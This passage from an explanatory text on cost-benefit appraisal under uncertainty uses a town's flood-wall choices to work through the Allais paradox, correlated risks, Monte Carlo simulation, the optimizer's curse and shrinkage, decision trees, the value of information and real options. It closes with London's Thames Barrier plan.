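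The statistician Leonard Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he made these choices when he first saw the problem. He then rearranged the prizes by ticket, as in the table. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage decided that his original preference for D was a mistake and corrected it as he would an error in arithmetic.

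Not everyone does, even after seeing the table. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B gave up a certain million, and may feel worse about it than someone who draws it after choosing D and was probably going to get nothing anyway. If so, the two "nothings" are different outcomes with different utilities, and the choices are consistent. But if a theorist may redescribe the outcomes freely, almost any set of choices becomes consistent, and the theory rules out almost nothing.

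The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), accepts the Allais choices as reasonable and changes the theory. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes how much the person cares about a chance of doing better than the worst case. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 60% chance of improvement counts as only 36%. With that function, and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, £1 million and £5 million, A comes out ahead of B and D ahead of C, as Allais's subjects preferred.

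The town's choice doesn't depend on this dispute. If utility equals money and r(p) = p², no wall is worth about 286, the low wall 335 and the high wall 400. Under ordinary expected utility, the high wall beats the low wall for any utility function in which extra money adds less and less utility, because it leaves the town with more money on average and no spread in outcomes.

The choice of formula would matter if the safer plan cost more. Suppose the high wall cost 135 and left the town with a sure 365. The low wall would still leave 378 on average and have a certainty equivalent of 367 under logarithmic utility, so it would be slightly better on both measures. Under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², the low wall is worth only 335, so the town should build the high wall. But the high wall is also better under ordinary expected utility with η = 2, where the low wall is worth 355. One cautious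 choice therefore can't show which theory the town's residents follow. An analyst would need their answers to many such choices, including some like Allais's.

The main argument against Buchak's theory is that a person who follows it may sometimes be better off, by their own standards, refusing free information that bears on a decision. This never happens under expected utility. Buchak accepts this consequence, but critics think it shows that the theory is a poor guide to rational choice.

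The Allais pattern causes a more immediate problem for public appraisal, because analysts base many of their prices on what people say or do. If residents will pay far more to cut their risk of flooding from 1% to zero than from 11% to 10%, a survey about complete protection will give a much higher value per unit of risk than a survey about partial protection. An analyst who agrees with Savage would correct the difference as an error, while one who agrees with Buchak would keep it.

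## Plans with many interacting parts

Each of the town's plans so far has been a single wall. Most public plans have many parts, such as a railway's track, signals and stations. An analyst can value each part once and add up the values of the parts in a plan only if each part is worth the same whatever else the plan includes.

Suppose the town could also dig a storage basin upstream. Like the low wall, it costs 50 and prevents 120 of damage if the hazard is high and all 60 if it is low. Taken alone, the wall and the basin each have an expected net benefit of 34. Together they prevent 240 of damage if the hazard is high, but still only 60 if it is low, because either one would prevent all the damage in that case. Their expected benefit is 0.4 × 240 + 0.6 × 60 = 132 for a cost of 100, a net benefit of 32. The second measure adds 48 of benefit for 50 of cost, so the town should build only one.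 Two separate appraisals would approve both and overstate their combined net benefit as 68.

Other parts are worthless without each other. The UK government gives the example of a railway extension that needs refurbished stations, new track and a signalling system. Suppose the finished line would bring £300 million of benefits. Valuing each part by what the line would lose without it gives £300 million for each of the three, while valuing each part by what it would bring by itself gives zero for each. The government therefore tells officials to appraise the railway as a whole, and then to compare signalling systems on the assumption that the line will go ahead, without giving the signals a share of the railway's benefits. If the signals then turn out to cost far more than the railway's appraisal assumed, the officials choosing between signalling systems have no reason to ask whether the line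 is still worth building.

### Risks that share a cause

Suppose a stream runs through the town into the river. A gate across its mouth would keep the river out, but the stream would back up behind the gate unless a pump lifted the water over it. The gate and the pump prevent damage of 100, but only if both work. Each works with probability 0.7, and the pair costs 55.

If the gate and the pump fail independently, both work with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the expected net benefit is 49 − 55 = −6. If instead they run on the same electricity supply, and only a power cut can stop either of them, they succeed or fail together. Both then work with probability 0.7, and the expected net benefit is 70 − 55 = +15. An engineer who inspected the gate and the pump separately would report the same reliability in both cases.

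Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the two successes, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always go the same way, the expected net benefit is

100 × (0.49 + 0.21ρ) − 55 = −6 + 21ρ

so the pair is worth building if ρ is above about 0.29.

The effect reverses for backups. Suppose the town buys two pumps, either of which could do the whole job, for the same 55. If they fail independently, at least one works with probability 0.91 and the expected net benefit is 36. If they share a power supply, the expected net benefit is only 15.

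Dependence between the parts of a plan doesn't change the expected value of their sum. The ten-part project described earlier, in which each part costs £10 million or £20 million, has an expected cost of £130 million whether or not the parts go wrong together. But the chance that it costs more than £150 million is about 5% if the parts are independent and 30% if all their costs depend on a single cause, such as a steel shortage.

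### Average inputs give the wrong average output

Suppose a wall keeps out water up to 3 metres, and the worst flood in its lifetime is equally likely to reach 2, 3 or 4 metres. An analyst who puts the average height, 3 metres, into the damage model calculates zero damage. But a 4-metre flood does damage of 90, so the average damage is 30.

If f turns an input x into an output, the average output, E[f(x)], generally differs from the output at the average input, f(E[x]). The two are equal when f is a straight line. When the curve bends upwards, as it does when each extra metre of water does more harm than the last, using the average input underestimates the average output, and when the curve bends downwards, it overestimates it. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.

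Division by an uncertain quantity is also nonlinear, so dividing by its average differs from averaging the possible results. If a vaccination programme is equally likely to cost £10 or £30 per child, £1 million will reach either 100,000 children or about 33,000, an average of about 67,000. Dividing £1 million by the average cost of £20 gives 50,000.

Costs also change with scale. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that directs donors' money to the programmes it estimates will do the most good per dollar. In 2020 it funded New Incentives, a charity that pays families in northern Nigeria small sums to have their children vaccinated. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar about past grants, its staff said the programme had cost about half the roughly $40 per child they expected. This was partly because the programme spread fixed costs, such as head-office staff, over more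 children. The charity also found savings, and Nigeria's currency fell against the dollar. An analyst who multiplied a pilot scheme's cost per child by the number of children in the full programme would have missed the effect of spreading the fixed costs.

The error from using average inputs can be small. Tanae Rao's *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* reports that putting a probability distribution on every input in GiveWell's models changed the average results only very slightly. Flood damage estimates are more sensitive to averaging, because there is no damage until the water reaches the top of the wall.

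### Monte Carlo simulation

With three river levels an analyst can work out the average by hand. With twenty uncertain inputs, each with ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Monte Carlo simulation samples them:

1. Write a model that turns the inputs into a net benefit for each plan.
2. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution, and specify which inputs tend to move together.
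3. Draw a value for every input at random, and run the model for every plan on the same draw, so that all the plans face the same future.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. Average each plan's results, and count how often it loses money or beats its rivals.

The sampling error in the average is the standard deviation of the results (their typical distance from the average) divided by the square root of the number of runs. If results have a standard deviation of 100, then 10,000 runs give an error of about 1, and reducing it to 0.1 takes a million runs.

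The method shows how wide the range of outcomes is. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) includes a simplified model of a mosquito-net campaign in Uganda. The best guess was that the nets did 18 times as much good as giving away the same money in cash, and the middle half of the outcomes ran from 7 to 27 times as much.

More runs can't correct a wrong input. If the analyst draws the gate's success and the pump's success separately, the simulation treats them as independent and gives −6. If the two share a power supply and the right answer is +15, a million runs will still give −6, just more precisely.

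Leaving out some of the uncertainty can also bias a comparison. Rao imagines two charities. One relies on trials with narrow margins of error, but those trials took place in a different city and with closer supervision than the charity can provide. The other relies on trials that closely match what it does but have wider margins. An analyst who simulates only the published margins of error will make the second charity look riskier, although the first charity's results may be harder to predict.

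Errors in data can be far larger than the ranges analysts put around their estimates. In 2022 GiveWell gave about $65 million for chlorine dispensers at water points in Africa, expecting about half of the local people to use them. Independent surveys later found about a third as many users as expected. According to GiveWell's staff, most of the gap came from three or four departures from the monitoring rules, such as visiting the wrong households or misreading the chlorine tests. Four errors that each inflate a figure by 30% will together nearly triple it. A simulation that varied use by a few percentage points around the monitoring figure would have missed this.

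The model may also leave out something important, a problem called structural uncertainty. Suppose the town stands on gravel, and floodwater can seep under any wall and come up in the streets. A model without seepage will never show this flooding, however many river levels it samples. An analyst who thinks of seepage can add it as another uncertain input, though this doesn't help with omissions that nobody has thought of. If q is the chance that the ground is porous enough to make any wall useless, the high wall's expected net benefit is 156 × (1 − q) − 100 and the low wall's is 84 × (1 − q) − 50. The high wall has the larger expected net benefit until q reaches about 31%.

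Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, point out that a large organisation usually has several models bearing on one decision. They don't think disagreement between models is necessarily bad, because two models built in different ways can improve a decision if everyone can see how they differ. But people who treat the models as interchangeable may choose badly. They also warn that uncertainty can get lost when one model feeds another. For example, a river engineer might know that a flood could reach anywhere from 2 to 4 metres in a town that floods only above 3 metres. If the economist receives only the figure of 3 metres, the economist's model will show no flood damage.

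### From 576 plans to five

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of parts. The UK government's handbook has an example of a road programme between five cities, in which officials must make a choice in each of five categories:

| Category | Active choices | Choices left after rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope (how many cities to link) | 4 | 3 |
| Solution (refurbish, build new, or both) | 4 | 3 |
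| Delivery (which contractor) | 3 | 2 |
| Implementation (how fast) | 3 | 2 |
| Funding | 4 | 1 |

Leaving aside business as usual, there are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 576 combinations. Nobody can do a full cost-benefit analysis of each, so the government recommends narrowing them down in a workshop first. Officials and experts take the categories in order and rate each of the 18 choices green (the best), amber (acceptable) or red (rejected). In the example, 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 36 combinations remain, and officials assemble their shortlist of about five plans from them.

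The weakness of the filter is that officials rate each category assuming the green choices from the earlier ones. A choice that is bad in most company but excellent with one particular partner can be thrown out before anyone considers the partner. Suppose the road programme came down to two choices, with these net benefits in £ millions:

| | Public and private money | Tolls |
| --- | --- | --- |
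| Link three cities | 20 | 5 |
| Link all five cities | −10 | 40 |

Officials who choose the scope first, assuming ordinary funding, will reject the five-city road. When they then choose the funding, they will reject tolls, because the shorter road is worth 20 with ordinary funding and 5 with tolls. They end up with the plan worth 20 and never consider the five-city toll road, which is worth 40 because only the longer road attracts enough traffic to pay for itself.

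Affordability is one of the tests for a red rating, yet it depends heavily on funding, which officials consider last. The government partly allows for this. It describes the process as iterative, amber choices preserve some unusual combinations, and officials may return to the longlist if new evidence emerges. But the government tells them to give red choices no further consideration, and rejecting those choices is the most likely way to lose a good combination. Dent and colleagues see the same risk whenever analysts cut many possible actions down to a few.

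A quick safeguard is to go through the categories a second time in a different order. In the small example, officials who began with funding and had the five-city road in mind would find the toll road immediately. Officials could also ask, for every pair of choices from different categories, whether the two help or hinder each other. Checking the 129 such pairs in the road example would take a long workshop, but that is much less work than 576 appraisals. Pairwise checks would still miss a benefit that appears only when three particular choices are combined.

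### Why the winning plan disappoints

The more plans an analyst compares, the more the estimate for the winning plan tends to overstate its value. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the analyst's estimates are unbiased, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have a standard deviation of £20 million. The highest estimate will almost certainly be too high. On average it will be 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the winning plan will look about £31 million better than it is. With three plans the figure is £17 million, and with thirty it is £41 million.

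Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs even when nobody is optimistic, so correcting for optimism bias doesn't remove it. The curse is smaller when the plans' true values differ, because the best plan is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gap between neighbours equals one standard deviation of the estimation error, the chosen plan's value is overstated by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the best plan is chosen 73% of the time. The original paper gave an overstatement of 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation.

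Estimates for plans that share parts also share errors. If all ten estimates depend on the same traffic forecast, a mistake in it raises or lowers them all together and gives none an advantage. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the ten-plan figure falls from £31 million to about £15 million.

The curse also applies within a single plan, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Suppose an analyst for a national flood programme picks the better-looking of two designs in each of 20 districts, the designs are equally good, and the errors are the same size as before. On average, the analyst overestimates the value of the chosen design by £11 million per district, and of the whole programme by about £226 million. The errors don't cancel across districts, because in each one the analyst has picked the estimate that is more likely to be too high.

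If every estimate is equally uncertain, choosing the plan with the highest one is still the right decision, but the plan will tend to do less good than estimated. This matters when the alternative is to do nothing, since a plan worth −10 can easily look like +20. When some estimates are much more uncertain than others, choosing the highest is no longer the right decision. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half of the estimates had errors four times as large as those in the other half. The top estimate belonged to one of the highly uncertain charities 93% of the time, and that charity was usually not the best. A donor who ignored the highly uncertain charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the top estimate.

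### Shrinking an estimate

The usual correction pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and pulls the shakier ones further. Write μ for a plan's true net benefit and V for its estimate. Suppose that the true values of plans like this one are spread around an average m with standard deviation τ, and that the estimate's error has standard deviation σ, with normal distributions for both. The spread of true values is called the prior, because it represents what the analyst believes before seeing the estimate. By Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability of each possible μ is now proportional to

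exp[−(μ − m)² ÷ 2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)² ÷ 2σ²]

This is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak. At the peak, (V − μ) ÷ σ² = (μ − m) ÷ τ², and solving for μ gives

adjusted estimate = αV + (1 − α)m, where α = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

If a plan has an estimate of 60 with an error of 20, and the prior is centred on 0 with a spread of 10, then α is 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is 12. A rival plan with an estimate of 30 and an error of 5 has an α of 0.8, so its adjusted estimate is 24, which is twice the first plan's even though its original estimate was half as large.

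If the assumed prior and error size are right, the adjusted estimate needs no further correction for selection. Among all plans with an adjusted estimate of 12, the true values average 12, so choosing the plan with the highest adjusted estimate doesn't lead to disappointment on average. In titotal's simulation, the choice between the certain and the uncertain charities was right only about 30% of the time without the correction and 75% of the time with it.

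But the result depends heavily on the spread of the prior. If true values typically vary by 20 instead of 10, the estimate of 60 shrinks only to 30. The ranking of the two plans in the example reverses when the spread is about 19. So an analyst has to know how much plans of this type really differ, which is often as hard as knowing how good any one of them is.

### Where the prior comes from

One answer is to get the prior from the estimates themselves. If an analyst has estimates for many similar plans, their variance should be about τ² + σ², so subtracting the error variance σ² leaves τ². If the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 and the errors have one of 20, τ is √(625 − 400) = 15, and an estimate of 60 shrinks to about 22 if the average is 0. As titotal says, though, nobody observes the true values or the errors separately. If the errors had a standard deviation of 15, the same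 estimate would shrink only to about 38, and if they had one of 24, it would shrink to about 5.

GiveWell and its critics have argued publicly about this for years. GiveWell estimates cost-effectiveness as a multiple of the good done by handing out cash, and its researchers adjust the inputs rather than applying the shrinkage formula to the result. One long-running study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by a surprisingly large amount, and nobody has repeated the study, so GiveWell counts only 13% of the effect. It takes the results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value because several good trials agree. GiveWell says it adjusts the inputs because people have better intuitions about how much a pill could raise someone's income than about how cost-effective a whole programme could be.

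Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, wanted it to simulate every programme and rank them by a low point in the range of results, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, since its inputs are already adjusted for uncertainty. The objection is sound if the inputs have been adjusted, but GiveWell found cases where they hadn't been. It had cut the estimated value of mosquito nets for insecticide resistance by 59% in Chad and by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, based on tests so noisy that results within many countries ran from 0% to 100%. Pulling each country's estimate towards the regional average would be shrinkage with a prior taken from the data, and GiveWell said it might do something similar.

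titotal isn't fully persuaded by the rest of the defence, because GiveWell still judges each programme by itself and doesn't allow for having picked the best of many. Two programmes that have had equal scrutiny can still differ greatly in how uncertain they are, and the shakier one would keep its advantage. Rao tried the formula on GiveWell's top charities and found that New Incentives fell from second place to fourth. With only an eighth of the uncertainty included, the order didn't change, so a half-finished account of the uncertainty can give a false all-clear. Rao called the exercise rough and has since withdrawn some of the arguments.

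Another critic, the former GiveWell analyst Christian Smith, thinks the formula is the problem. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Smith accepts that shrinkage may work well for organisations with long records of estimates and results. Most charities have no such record, and Smith thinks that a prior based on a hunch only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Smith would rather assess a programme with several different models, consult experts, and favour projects with observable results.

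That is good advice for gathering evidence, but anyone who then ranks programmes by their estimates is still choosing a prior. The formula leaves an estimate of 60 at 60 when τ is infinite, which means believing beforehand that a programme could be any amount better or worse than the others. Hardly anybody believes that, so a rough prior is likely to do less damage, especially if the analyst shows the ranking for several values of τ.

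A record of results would settle much of the argument. If an evaluator plotted the measured results of many grants against the original estimates, the slope of the line would be α. Funding only the grants with high estimates wouldn't distort the slope, as long as the estimate was the only reason for choosing them. GiveWell has begun to collect such results. New Incentives did about twice as well as forecast, the dispensers did much worse, and a mosquito-net campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did about as well as forecast. GiveWell couldn't say with much confidence what its support for pneumonia treatment in Tanzania had achieved, because the government there was already working on the problem. Four grants are far too few to estimate a slope. Transport planners have more data, in Flyvbjerg and Bester's database of finished projects.

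## Plans that contain later decisions

Every plan so far except the raisable wall has been a fixed plan, with all its steps settled at the start. In year 10, once it knows the hazard, the town will decide whether to raise that wall. A contingent plan says what to do later depending on what people have learned, and analysts usually value one with a decision tree.

The raisable wall costs 10 more than the low wall because its foundations are strong enough to carry a high one. The further 60 for raising it is a present value, like the example's other figures. Suppose too that a new riverside road will soon cover the site, so the town must lay the foundations of any wall now rather than wait until year 10.

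### Solving a tree from the end backwards

A decision tree has choice points, where the decision-maker picks a branch, and chance points, where the branch depends on events outside the decision-maker's control. Each path ends in an end value, the net benefit of everything that happens along it. By convention, squares mark choice points, circles mark chance points and triangles mark end values.

The town's tree starts with a square with four branches: no wall, the low wall, the high wall and the raisable wall. Each branch leads to a circle, where the hazard turns out to be high with probability 0.4 or low with probability 0.6. On the raisable wall's branch, each hazard level leads to another square, where the town either raises the wall or leaves it.

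Nobody can value the raisable wall without knowing what the town will do in year 10, so the analyst starts there and works back:

1. If the hazard is high, the unraised wall prevents 120 of damage, a net benefit of 60. Raising it prevents all 300 for a total cost of 120, a net benefit of 180. The town raises the wall.
2. If the hazard is low, the wall already prevents all the damage, and its net benefit is 0. Raising it would waste 60. The town leaves it.
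3. The value of the circle before these choices is 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 0 = 72.
4. At the first square, the raisable wall's 72 beats the high wall's 56, the low wall's 34 and the 0 for building nothing.

The resulting plan is to build the raisable wall now, with an instruction to raise it only if the hazard proves high. The alternatives to that instruction do much worse.

| Rule for year 10 | Net benefit, high hazard | Net benefit, low hazard | Expected net benefit |
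| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never raise | 60 | 0 | 24 |
| Always raise | 180 | −60 | 36 |
| Raise only if the hazard is high | 180 | 0 | 72 |
| Raise only if the hazard is low | 60 | −60 | −12 |

If an analyst has to enter the raisable wall in an ordinary appraisal as one settled path, the only choices are the first two rows. At either value, 24 or 36, the raisable wall loses to the high wall, so the town rejects its best plan. The town could always ignore the news and follow any fixed plan that uses the same wall, so being able to adjust can't make the contingent plan worth less than the best of those fixed plans. An appraisal that allows no adjustment can therefore undervalue flexible plans but never overvalue them, and it doesn't change the value of the others.

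Simulation alone doesn't remove the error. If the model never raises the wall, ten thousand random futures will still average 24, so the model has to include the instruction for raising it. The opposite mistake is to let the computer pick the best wall separately in each simulated future. This assumes the town knows today what it won't learn until year 10, and the answer comes out at 86.

The tree can also account for the town's dislike of risk. With the wealth of 500 and the logarithmic utility used earlier, the raisable wall leaves the town with 380 if the hazard is high and 440 if it is low. Its certainty equivalent is about 415, compared with 400 for the high wall, so the raisable wall is still better even though its outcome is uncertain.

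### Finding out sooner

The 86 has a use of its own. Suppose a study could tell the town today which hazard it faces. It would build the high wall if the hazard was high, for a net benefit of 200, and the low wall if it was low, for 10. Before the study reports, the town expects 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10 = 86. The most the study can be worth is the difference between this and what the town could expect without it:

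value of perfect information = E[maxₐ N(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[N(a, θ)]

where θ is the unknown hazard, a is the plan, N(a, θ) is the net benefit of that plan under that hazard, and maxₐ means the best available plan. In the first term the town chooses after learning θ, and in the second it chooses before.

Perfect information is worth 86 − 56 = 30 if only the two simple walls are available, and 86 − 72 = 14 if the raisable wall is available too.

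| | Hazard unknown until year 10 | Hazard known today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High and low walls only | 56 | 86 |
| Raisable wall also available | 72 | 86 |

The table also gives the value of flexibility. The option of building a raisable wall is worth 16 if the hazard is unknown and nothing if the town already knows it. A council that added the 30 for the study to the 16 for the raisable wall would expect to gain 46 from having both, but would gain only 30.

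Flexibility and early information partly replace each other because both let the town match its wall to the hazard. The study lets it do so at the start, and the raisable wall lets it do so in year 10, at some extra expense. A high wall costs 120 when built in two stages and 100 when built at once, and a raisable wall that stays low costs 60 instead of 50. The average extra expense is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, which is what the study is still worth when the town can build a raisable wall.

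Later information, by contrast, increases the value of flexibility, which is useless without it. If the town would not learn the hazard before the damage came, the raisable wall would be worth at most 36 and the town should not build it. Anyone who pays for an adjustable design should therefore also pay for the measurements needed to decide when to adjust it.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose the study identifies the hazard correctly 80% of the time, whether it is high or low. It will report a high hazard with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the hazard really is high is 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 73%, after that report and about 14% after a report of a low hazard. With only the simple walls, the town builds the high wall after a report of a high hazard and the low wall after a report of a low one. Its expected value is 69.6, so the study is worth 13.6.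 If the raisable wall is also available, the town builds that instead of the low wall after a report of a low hazard. Its expected value rises to 73.6, but the study is worth only 1.6. A council might reasonably pay 5 for the study in the first case, but that would waste money in the second.

Similar effects appear in a larger model. Storage for wind and solar power is improving fast, and nobody knows which technology will turn out cheapest. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (Langtry and Choudhary, 2025) models a site near Rotterdam that would combine wind, solar and storage to supply industry. The option to resize the equipment after learning more about storage cut the total cost by 18% on average. Adding the option to switch to a different storage technology cut it by a further 13%, much more than it cost to keep the alternatives open.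 But using two storage technologies cut the park's costs by 14% and gave much of the same benefit as the option to switch, which was then no longer worth its price.

Langtry and Choudhary also give a formula for the value of having more choices when the news arrives. It is the average, over the possible news, of the best result from the longer list of choices minus the best result from the shorter list. This difference is zero unless the news makes one of the added choices the best, so an option that would not be the best after any plausible news adds no value.

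### The same method for any number of steps

The mathematician Richard Bellman turned this backward solution into a general rule in the 1950s. The value of a position is the best available action's immediate net benefit plus the discounted expected value of the next position:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { Nₜ(s, a) + [1 ÷ (1 + r)] × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₊₁(s′) }

Here t is the year and s is the position, meaning everything that affects the future from then on. For the town, the position includes both the wall it has and what it knows about the hazard. In position s, the town can take an action a, which brings a net benefit of Nₜ(s, a) that year. The discount rate is r. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to position s′ next year, and the sum runs over all the positions the town might reach. V is zero after the final year. The analyst calculates V for the last year first and then works back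 to the present.

To apply the rule to the town with a discount rate of 3%, note that a pound today is worth 1.03¹⁰, or about £1.34, in year 10. In that year's money, raising the wall costs 80.6 and prevents damage of 403.2 if the hazard is high, for a value of 322.5. If the hazard is low, leaving the wall alone prevents damage of 80.6. Back in the present, the raisable wall is worth

−60 + (0.4 × 322.5 + 0.6 × 80.6) ÷ 1.34 = −60 + 132 = 72

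The original 60 doesn't appear in the year-10 sums because by then the town has spent it and can't get it back. The UK government tells officials to leave such sunk costs out of an appraisal, but still to consider whether they could sell the asset or put it to another use.

Bellman's rule saves a lot of work. If the news in year 10 could take four forms, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for when to raise the wall. Working backwards takes only four comparisons, one for each form of the news, because the best choice after one piece of news doesn't depend on what the town would have done after another. This requires the position s to include everything relevant. For example, if an old wall costs more to raise than a new one, s has to include the wall's age.

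### Building on a marsh

Some decisions can't be reversed. A council that keeps a marsh can still build on it later, but once it builds, it can't get the marsh back. In 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separate work by the French economist Claude Henry, showed that ordinary appraisals are biased towards the irreversible choice when better information will arrive later. This is true even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.

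Suppose building on a marsh now would bring a net benefit of 10 over the next ten years. By then, scientists will know how much the marsh matters for wildlife and holding floodwater. If it matters little, which has a probability of 0.6, having buildings there will be worth 40 more from then on than having the marsh. If it matters a lot, having buildings there will be worth 50 less. The expected later benefit of building is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4.

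A council that waits ten years will build if the marsh proves unimportant and keep the marsh otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. This is 10 more than the benefit of building now, which is 10 + 4 = 14. An analyst who works with averages would still recommend building now, because they would value waiting at only 4, the average benefit of building in ten years.

The analyst's mistake was to leave out the value of learning before making the later choice. Economists call this quasi-option value. If X is the later net benefit of building, it equals

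E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0) = 24 − 4 = 20

Building now makes sense only if the first ten years bring more than 20. Quasi-option value is never negative, because a council that learns X can always do what it would have done anyway. The economist Jon Conrad pointed out in 1980 that quasi-option value is the expected value of information to someone who has kept the choice open, and the textbook chapter *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2017) also treats it as a type of information value. It differs from the option value that Weisbrod proposed for parks.

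The result does not always favor waiting. If the only way to find out whether the marsh matters is to drain a corner of it, the value of learning is a reason to start building. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, as when a town floods before it builds a wall or a rare bird dies out while a council studies its habitat. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that in more general problems the prospect of better information can shift the best first step toward either acting or waiting.

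### Waiting as an option

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their real options approach treats the chance to invest like a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price. In their opening example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

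Building now has a net present value of $600, because sales at an average price of $200 are worth $2,200. An ordinary appraisal would approve it. But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price goes up:

0.5 × (−1,600 ÷ 1.1 + 3,000) ≈ $773

The option to wait is worth the difference, about $173. The firm gives up a year's sales but avoids building a factory that could never recover its cost.

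This $173 combines the quasi-option value with the loss from delay. If the firm had to wait a year and then build without learning the price, it would expect about $545. Learning the price first raises that to $773, and this gain of about $227 is the quasi-option value. Delay alone lowers the expected value from $600 to $545, a loss of about $55. Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves $173, after rounding. Paul Mensink and Till Requate showed in 2005 that Dixit and Pindyck's option value always equals the quasi-option value plus the gain or loss from pure postponement. An appraiser who adds both the option value and the quasi-option value to a plan's value therefore counts the benefit of learning twice.

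A trader can copy the payoff of a share option by borrowing money and holding the right number of shares, so the option's price doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether the share will rise. Risks such as a river's flood hazard aren't traded, so an analyst who values a public project as a real option usually has to estimate the probabilities.

When a project's worth moves unpredictably all the time, there is a neat rule for how long to wait. Let W be what the finished project would be worth today and K its cost. Under Dixit and Pindyck's assumptions, £1 paid when the worth first reaches some higher level W* is worth (W ÷ W*)ⁿ today, for a number n greater than 1. A plan to wait until then is therefore worth

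(W* − K) × (W ÷ W*)ⁿ

The best W* makes this as large as possible. Setting its rate of change with W* to zero gives W* = n(W* − K), and so

W* = K × n ÷ (n − 1)

which is always more than K. The value of n depends on the interest rate r, the yearly volatility σ, and the yearly benefit y that people lose by waiting, as a share of the project's worth:

n = ½ − (r − y) ÷ σ² + √{[(r − y) ÷ σ² − ½]² + 2r ÷ σ²}

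With r and y both at 4% and σ at 20%, n is 2, so a firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ rises to 40%, the multiple rises to about 3.7. If σ stays at 20% but y, the yearly loss from waiting, rises to 8%, the multiple falls to about 1.4.

This last figure matters most for public plans. A town that already floods every other winter loses a lot by waiting, so it has little reason to hold out for a high ratio of benefits to costs, while a town whose hazard will become serious only in 40 years loses almost nothing by waiting. ACIL Allen Consulting's *Adaptive investment management using a real options approach in transport planning* makes the related point that real options add most to cost-benefit analysis where a project has both uncertainty and room to adapt.

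### London's next flood barrier

The Thames Barrier in east London closes against storm tides. Together with 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and gates, it protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion of homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The sea at the mouth of the estuary rose by an average of about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The barrier will eventually not be enough, but nobody knows when that will happen.

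The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) compares one major investment, meant to last until the end of the century, with a series of smaller steps that later officials could speed up, slow down or change. It rejects the single investment because it would be expensive, would damage the environment, and might become a "white elephant" if the flood risk rose more slowly than forecast.

Their cost-benefit analysis left two leading options for the period after 2070: modifying the existing barrier, or building a new one downstream at Long Reach. The new barrier was slightly better economically, while the environmental assessment favoured the existing system. Until 2070, both plans called for the same maintenance and improvements to the existing defences, so officials could recommend those works immediately and leave the choice of barrier until 2050. They couldn't wait longer because a new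 barrier might take 20 years to plan and build.

The plan put the cost at £1.5 billion for the first 25 years, £1.8 billion for the next 15, and £6 billion to £7 billion for the rest of the century, in the prices of the time. About two thirds of the spending therefore came after the date for choosing the barrier. Much of the saving from waiting comes from discounting, not from learning. At British discount rates, £6.5 billion of work in 2065 had a present value of about £1.1 billion in 2010, so doing it all in 2010 would have cost over £5 billion more in present value. Waiting also sacrificed little benefit. According to ClimateChangePost's *Benefits of protecting London from the sea*, a summary of a 2013 study by Penning-Rowsell and colleagues, better protection would generally not be worth its cost until climate change and development had added to the risk, from 2050 towards 2070.

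Keeping the choice open also has drawbacks. Planners have to stop others from building on the possible barrier sites, and engineers have to put in foundations that can carry taller defences, which costs more at the start. Officials also have to monitor ten indicators they chose, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes, to decide when to bring each step forward or put it off.

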